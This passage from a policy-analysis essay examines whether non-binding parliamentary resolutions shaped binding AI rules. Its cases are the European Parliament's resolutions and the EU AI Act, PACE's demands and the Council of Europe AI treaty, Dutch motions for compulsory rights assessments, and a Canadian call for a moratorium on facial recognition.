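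Counting citations also treats a resolution as a single unit. The AI Act proposal would presumably count as a success for the 2020 ethics resolution, because the Commission discussed it in the proposal's memorandum. Yet the proposal left out the resolution's official ethics certificate, its whistleblower clause and its duty concerning the gender gap.

Replies have a similar weakness, since the Commission can welcome a resolution and still propose nothing. The original complaint in the draft opinion was that most INLs since 2011 did not result in a "positive reply". Marion Walsmann, a Member of Parliament, proposed an amendment, listed in Parltrack's *13 Amendments of Marion WALSMANN related to 2020/2132(INI)* (2021), that changed this to a complaint that the Commission had not submitted "any appropriate proposal".

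Influence can also run from the Commission to Parliament. When von der Leyen promised in 2019 to answer INLs with legislation, she also said that her Commissioners would work "hand-in-hand" with Parliament "at every stage of designing and debating resolutions" (quoted in Best). Members might use these contacts to win the Commission over before a vote, but the Commission could also steer them towards requests it was ready to grant. The final resolution would look the same in both cases.

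According to Ridley, Maurer and Wolf proposed that the Commission acknowledge Parliament's contribution to each proposal in a "legislative footprint". This would be good evidence of Parliament's influence only if it covered individual clauses; otherwise it would be little better than a citation. *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement* (Wahl, 2026) reports that Parliament approved a new agreement between the two institutions on 11 March 2026. The agreement strengthens follow-up in other ways. A European Parliament summary says it includes a commitment that the responsible Commissioner will discuss any planned withdrawal of a proposal with Parliament's committees. Members would have welcomed such a discussion before the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, though it would not have let them stop the withdrawal.

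### Did a resolution prompt the proposal?

A resolution could affect a law by prompting the Commission to propose it, supplying some of its wording, committing Parliament to a position before the trilogue, or giving campaigners a text to cite.

None of the 2020 resolutions prompted the AI Act, since the Commission was already planning it. The robotics resolution of February 2017 came early enough to have helped put AI on the Commission's agenda. But it was mainly about robots and who should pay for the damage they cause, and no part of the AI Act's design clearly comes from it.

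The AI Liability Directive is a better candidate, because the Commission proposed it after Parliament had formally asked for a liability law. But the Commission was already studying liability when Parliament voted, so it might have proposed something anyway.

### Did Parliament's wording reach the law?

The best evidence that the Commission borrowed from Parliament would be an unusual detail that appears in both their texts and that nobody else had suggested. The Commission could have arrived at a more common idea on its own or taken it from someone else.

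The AI Act contains few of the ideas that only Parliament had suggested. More of them should have survived if the Commission had worked from Parliament's 2020 model law. Credit scoring and student assessment are the entries most likely to have been borrowed, but both are obvious uses to worry about, and two matching entries in long lists are weak evidence of borrowing.

The Commission's proposal included documentation, record-keeping and human oversight six months before the October 2021 resolution discussed them. All three are in the Act, which can make the resolution look more influential than it was.

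Even in the ban on predicting crime, much of the wording comes from the Commission. Its 2021 proposal listed "individual risk assessments of natural persons" by police as high-risk, and the final ban uses similar language. Parliament moved some of these systems to the list of prohibited practices, but it did not use the wording of its own resolution.

The clearest match between a resolution and binding law is a clause outside the AI Act that bars EU funding for some autonomous weapons. Parliament could insert its 2018 wording there itself by amending a pending proposal, without relying on the Commission to copy it. An earlier programme had already restricted such funding, so the resolution probably influenced the wording more than the decision to have an exclusion.

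### Did the resolutions commit Parliament?

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included several ideas from its resolutions, such as strict limits on biometric identification, a ban on some kinds of crime prediction and a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The political groups had been forced to take sides on biometrics in the October 2021 debate, and about three in five voting Members supported a ban in both 2021 and 2023. Groups that had publicly voted for a ban may have found it embarrassing to abandon it 20 months later.

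The 2021 and 2023 votes took place in the same Parliament, elected in 2019. Its Members may have held the same opinions throughout, in which case the 2021 vote revealed a majority that already existed. The vote counts do not show whether some Members supported the 2023 position because of how they had voted in 2021.

The 2021 resolution may have given Members a starting point, but by 2023 Parliament had replaced or dropped several of its demands, including the moratorium on facial recognition and the ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions.

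Comparing the demands in Parliament's 2023 position gives a rough test of whether earlier resolutions mattered. Some demands, such as the FRIA and whistleblower protection, had been in earlier resolutions, while the ban on emotion recognition and the rules for foundation models, among others, were new. Parliament got at least part of what it wanted in both groups, so a demand evidently did not need an earlier resolution to survive the trilogue. There are too few cases to show whether an earlier resolution improved a demand's chances, and the comparison can't show whether it helped the demand get into the negotiating position.

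A resolution could also have warned the Council that Parliament might reject the law, much as Bardou and Delreux describe for treaties. Governments would then have had a reason to offer concessions early. However, in December 2022, fourteen months after the resolution, the Council asked for wider exceptions for live remote biometric identification (RBI) than the Commission had proposed. It may have expected to give some of them up later, but there is no sign that the resolution had softened its position.

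### Did campaigners use the text?

According to Computer Weekly, European Digital Rights (EDRi) thought the policing report, though not legally binding, could affect later debates on the AI Act. Campaigners for a ban could now say that a majority in Parliament wanted one too.

The campaigns had started earlier. In September 2021, the criminal justice group Fair Trials called for a ban on police and courts using AI to predict, profile or assess people's risk of criminal behaviour. Parliament opposed much the same practice in a resolution the following month, and Fair Trials congratulated the Members. This timing makes it hard to treat the resolution as the origin of the later ban. It doesn't prove that Fair Trials persuaded the Members, because a committee text with similar aims already existed by June.

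A campaign can also influence a law through a resolution. A group might persuade a committee to put its idea in a resolution, then cite that resolution when lobbying over the bill. The resolution would then have mattered even though the idea came from the group. Proving this would require finding Members or officials who changed their position because of the citation, which is much harder than finding campaigners who cited the resolution.

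### Did the same Members work on both?

Different people led the main resolutions and the AI Act. Ibán García del Blanco steered the 2020 ethics resolution, and Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, tabled the text on policing, according to Mangin. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led the work on the Act. There was some continuity, because Tudorache had chaired the special committee that prepared the May 2022 resolution. But that resolution described AI as a set of narrow tools, so the rules on foundation models that he later negotiated can hardly have come from it.

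There was more continuity among the committees. According to Parltrack, the civil liberties committee drafted the policing resolution, and Marcel Kolaja of the Greens drafted the internal market committee's opinion on it. These two committees later shared the lead on the AI Act. The 2020 model law came from the legal affairs committee, which did not lead on the Act. This may be one reason why, in 2023, Parliament took up more of its 2021 demands on policing than of the certificate it had designed in 2020, though the certificate would also have been expensive and unpopular with companies.

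Axel Voss is the best example of personal continuity, since he was rapporteur for both the 2020 liability resolution and the AI Liability Directive. He knew well what Parliament had asked for, but he could not get the directive adopted.

### Weighing the other explanations

The Commission's own plans explain most of the 2021 proposal, including the risk-based design and the main duties for high-risk systems. They can't explain the provisions Parliament added against the Commission's original approach, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the ban on some kinds of crime prediction.

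The Commission and Parliament drew on some of the same expert advice. Ridley cites a count of 327 active expert groups helping the Commission prepare policy and legislation. A committee text of the policing resolution (European Parliament, 2021) cites ethics guidelines from one of the Commission's groups, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. It also cites a Council of Europe charter on AI in the courts and a hearing the committee held the day after the White Paper came out. If two institutions read the same guidelines, their texts may agree without either having influenced the other.

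Campaigning explains some of Parliament's ambition on biometrics and policing, but campaigners had no votes in the trilogue. Governments' interests explain the exceptions for police and the first rules on general-purpose AI, which dealt with how companies share responsibility. ChatGPT's release made those rules far more prominent, and the Grok scandal similarly drew attention to nudification apps. Neither event explains the bans legislators had been discussing since 2021.

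| Demand | Other likely origin | Evidence on the resolution's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight (2020) | White Paper | Parliament's own additions mostly failed, which suggests a shared origin |
| Product liability rules for software (2020) | Commission's review of the 1985 directive | The review began before the vote, which suggests a shared origin |
| Whistleblower protection (2020) | Standard clause in EU laws | The Commission left it out; Parliament had to ask again in 2023 |
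| Ban on social scoring (2021) | Commission's expert group | The proposal already contained a ban |
| Ban on biometric surveillance in public (2021) | Campaigners and data protection authorities | A partial ban came first; the resolution may have helped Parliament ask for more |
| No predictions of who will commit a crime (2021) | Fair Trials and other campaigners | The ban came through Parliament, so some influence is possible |
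| Compulsory FRIA (2021) | Expert group and campaigners | The duty came through Parliament, so some influence is possible |
| No EU funding for autonomous weapons (2018) | Earlier defence programme | Nearly identical wording makes some influence likely |
| Action on nudification apps (2025) | Grok scandal | The scandal is a sufficient explanation |

The evidence on social scoring is slightly more complicated than the table suggests, because Parliament also called for a ban in January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal. That resolution matched the proposal in covering scoring by public authorities, whereas the expert group had recommended a more general ban. But the Commission had probably decided on a ban before Parliament voted, since a leaked draft of the proposal from the same month also banned social scoring.

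The FRIA is the hardest case to judge. The expert group's 2019 guidelines had already recommended such assessments for AI that might harm people's rights, so the idea did not begin in Parliament. Parliament added the duty when it amended the bill, but this doesn't show that its 2021 resolution was the reason. The committee could have taken the idea straight from the guidelines, or from campaigners who were asking for it while Members were drafting amendments.

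If an early draft of Parliament's 2023 article started from the resolution's paragraph on police and courts and then extended it to other deployers, that would be strong evidence that the resolution influenced the article. If the draft started from the expert group's guidelines, that would suggest that the resolution and the article drew on the guidelines separately.

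## Do the positions of other parliaments fare differently?

Other parliaments' positions mostly fare worse than the European Parliament's when governments disagree with them. An international assembly got the AI treaty it had called for, but not the rules it wanted on private companies. A Dutch motion for compulsory human rights assessments has so far led only to a recommendation. A Canadian committee called for a moratorium on facial recognition, and Canada's AI bill later died without a final vote. The European Parliament, by contrast, had the power to amend the AI Act or reject it.

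### A treaty already in preparation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and the similarly named Council of the EU. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopts its treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, must first give an opinion, as PACE explains, but the ministers do not have to follow it.

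On 22 October 2020, two days after the European Parliament adopted its model law, PACE's Standing Committee called for a binding instrument on AI. The committee acted for the whole Assembly and decided unanimously, according to PACE's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*. PACE's resolution, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), dismissed companies' voluntary ethics policies as inadequate. It called for independent oversight of AI, limits on its use by governments and companies to control people, and democratic oversight of the few large firms that dominate the technology. A recommendation of the same title asked the ministers for an instrument that covered the whole life cycle of AI systems and was "addressed to all stakeholders".

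The ministers had already set up a committee in 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible, so PACE did not start the work. But they had not yet decided to negotiate a binding treaty, and the Assembly may have encouraged them to do so. They replied more than eight months later in the Committee of Ministers' *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021). They cited their May 2021 decision to focus on a possible binding instrument and to aim to start negotiations within a year. They did not credit the Assembly with influencing this decision or say whether the instrument would cover companies.

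A new committee began negotiating the text in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 of its member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The result, the Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

### Each government chooses its rules for companies

Under Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a country must apply the rules to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and it can change that choice at any time.

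If a city hires a firm to run software that decides who gets public housing, the treaty's rules apply to that firm. If a private landlord uses the same software to choose tenants, the government decides which measures are appropriate.

PACE's formal opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), calls this "a significant loophole" and notes that the ministers' own feasibility committee had also wanted public and private bodies treated equally. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that the lack of clarity makes the law less predictable, which matters more because private companies develop and run so much AI.

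A government cannot use this choice to escape its existing human rights obligations, and it must report to the other parties on its measures within two years of joining.

The Assembly's lack of power is only one possible reason for this outcome. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the text as an international treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public and private bodies. The Assembly accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal systems so that countries worldwide could join. With a veto, the Assembly might have won stricter rules for companies, but fewer countries might have signed the treaty.

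### National security

In its 2020 texts, PACE called for protection against AI that governments use to control people, and the resolution gave mass surveillance through smartphones as an example. PACE did not discuss a national security exemption in these texts, but the treaty lets governments exempt some of the agencies most likely to carry out such surveillance.

Article 3(2) does not require a country to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Opinio Juris calls the first a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity. A private contractor working for an intelligence service could therefore benefit too.

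The exemption is not quite "blanket", because Article 3(2) adds an understanding that exempt activities comply with international law, including human rights law. But countries already have to comply with that law. A government could exempt its intelligence service from the treaty's own requirements, such as assessing risks and giving people a way to complain, though the service would still have to respect people's right to privacy.

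In 2024, PACE proposed that governments could restrict the treaty only where activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence. This would have required a government to justify an exemption, but under the adopted text it only has to show that the activity is "related" to national security.

### Eleven amendments

The national security proposal was one of 11 amendments in the opinion, which PACE adopted on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. At least nine of the 11 are missing from the treaty. Article 3 of the treaty matches, almost word for word, Article 3 of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Committee of Ministers had sent to PACE in March.

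In one of the rejected amendments, PACE wanted every country to create a mechanism for banning, suspending or limiting uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty requires a country only to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium, and only for uses that the country itself considers incompatible with those values. The text became firmer in one place after March. The word "should" was removed from the list of what a country's risk management has to include, a change PACE had not asked for.

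Another rejected amendment would have protected whistleblowers. The European Parliament got such a clause only once it could amend the AI Act, whereas PACE could only recommend changes to the treaty. The comparison isn't perfect, since the EU could refer to its existing whistleblower law, while the treaty's drafters would have had to agree on a new obligation for countries with very different laws.

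| PACE's demand, 2020 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Legally binding instrument | Kept, but not yet in force |
| Principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy | Mostly kept, in general terms |
| Coverage of companies as well as governments | Narrowed: full duties only for firms acting for public authorities |
| Coverage of the whole life cycle | Narrowed: most research, national security and defence exempt |
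| Independent oversight | Kept at national level |
| Democratic oversight of the largest AI companies | Dropped |

The Assembly was fairly satisfied with how the treaty handled its principles. Those principles were also the least controversial part of its request, and the treaty lets each country apply them in a way that suits its own legal system.

### One ratification so far

The treaty does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, according to Eunews. By 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no ratification of the AI treaty for 2 to 9 November.

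The EU's ratification does not count towards the three, because the EU is not a member state. Its 27 countries are member states, but none has signed in its own name. The three ratifications will therefore most likely have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

PACE also urged its member states to close the loophole themselves by choosing to apply the treaty fully to companies. The declarations on record show mixed results:

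- **Norway** will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies.
- **The EU** will do so through the AI Act. This adds little for companies that already have to follow the Act, and many of its duties do not apply yet.
- **Ukraine** has chosen "other appropriate measures".

Parliaments with the power to approve treaties have more say over them than PACE does, though less than they have over ordinary laws. The European Parliament consented to the convention in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It could have refused consent but could not rewrite Article 3. Some PACE members may get a similar vote in the national parliaments where they also sit.

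### A Dutch assessment that is still optional

The Dutch demand was far more specific. The government had commissioned a questionnaire from researchers at Utrecht University, called the Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA in Dutch). According to the university's *Dutch House of Representatives endorses mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms*, the questionnaire is meant to help organisations make informed and responsible decisions about using algorithms. The university links the motion to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

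Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022), in *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asked the government to require this assessment before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. They also wanted the results published where possible. The House of Representatives adopted the motion on 5 April 2022. ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) describes it as a rule for public institutions, though the motion's wording doesn't limit it to them.

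Such a motion does not bind the government. In 2022, State Secretary van Huffelen, the responsible minister, wrote in reference to a related motion that the assessment "could be" a suitable tool for high-risk government systems. In a later letter, published by the Dutch Senate, the government said it wanted to consider the April motion together with the new duties in the AI Act.

The House tried again in 2023. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) observed that officials were making little use of the assessment or the public register of algorithms. Her motion asked for both to be compulsory for all new high-risk algorithms in central government, and for every ministry to report each year on its progress with the register. It was narrower than the first motion, which had not been limited to central government or high-risk systems. A large majority supported the 2023 motion, according to Computable.

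The register has made some progress. The government told the House in a letter that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The assessment, however, remained voluntary. State Secretary van Marum wrote in the second half of 2025 that his ministry recommended it and was exploring whether to make it "more binding" for certain types of algorithm. He promised to tell parliament the outcome by the end of 2026.

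Waiting for the AI Act has also taken longer than the government could have expected. The Act's requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will now apply from December 2027, more than five and a half years after the first Dutch motion. It will also cover less than the motion would have, because it applies only to certain high-risk AI systems. The motion would have covered a simple set of fixed rules that flags benefit claims for investigation, but such rules may not count as AI under the Act.

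### A Canadian moratorium without a law

In October 2022, the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons published *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended a federal moratorium on facial recognition by police and industry, except where they had consulted the Privacy Commissioner or obtained court authorisation.

The government had introduced an AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, four months earlier. As introduced, the bill did not apply to federal government institutions, which include the national police force. To meet the committee's demand concerning that force, members would have had to widen the bill's scope as well as add a moratorium. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended and all unfinished government bills lapsed.

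Canada signed the Framework Convention five weeks later but has not ratified it. Even if it did, the treaty would not require a moratorium. The government would have to assess the need for one only if it considered a particular use of facial recognition incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Did a later vote make the difference?

| Demand | Timing | How precise | Later vote on a binding text | Position in late 2026 |
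|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE: binding instrument (2020) | Before negotiations | General | None, only an opinion | Treaty adopted, not in force |
| PACE: cover companies equally (2020) | Before negotiations | Fairly general | None, only an opinion | Narrowed |
| PACE: 11 amendments (2024) | After negotiations | Exact wording | None | At least nine missing |
| Dutch House: compulsory assessments (2022) | No bill pending | Names an existing tool | None so far | Recommended only |
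| Canadian committee: moratorium (2022) | After the bill | Fairly precise | Bill died first | AI bill never passed |

Neither timing nor precision explains these results well. PACE asked for equal coverage of companies long before the negotiations began but did not get it. The Dutch motion named a finished questionnaire, and the 2024 amendments were already worded as treaty text, yet both did worse than a general request for a binding instrument.

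The lack of a later vote explains the failures better, but it can't explain PACE's main success. PACE got a treaty without having a vote on it, because the governments were already considering one. A vote seems to matter most when a parliament wants something that the government doesn't.

The Dutch case shows that the power to legislate is not enough either. Members of the House can introduce their own bills, so they could have tried to make the assessment compulsory without waiting for ministers, but a bill would have taken much more work than a motion and needed the Senate's agreement. They passed two motions instead, which the government could postpone without losing anything. The European Parliament had more leverage in 2023 because it could hold up a law that governments wanted.

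Three countries or organisations are too few to establish a rule. Their demands also differed in size, since a moratorium on police technology is a much larger request than a questionnaire, and the bodies making them had different amounts of power. The Canadian case is especially weak evidence because nobody knows whether members would have used a final vote to insist on a moratorium.

The closest comparison is between the European Parliament's call for compulsory rights assessments in October 2021 and the Dutch motion six months later. Both were non-binding calls for much the same thing. The European Parliament then included its demand in its amendments to the AI Act, and a narrower version became law. That law will also apply in the Netherlands, so many Dutch public bodies will have to assess their high-risk AI systems because of the European Parliament's amendment.
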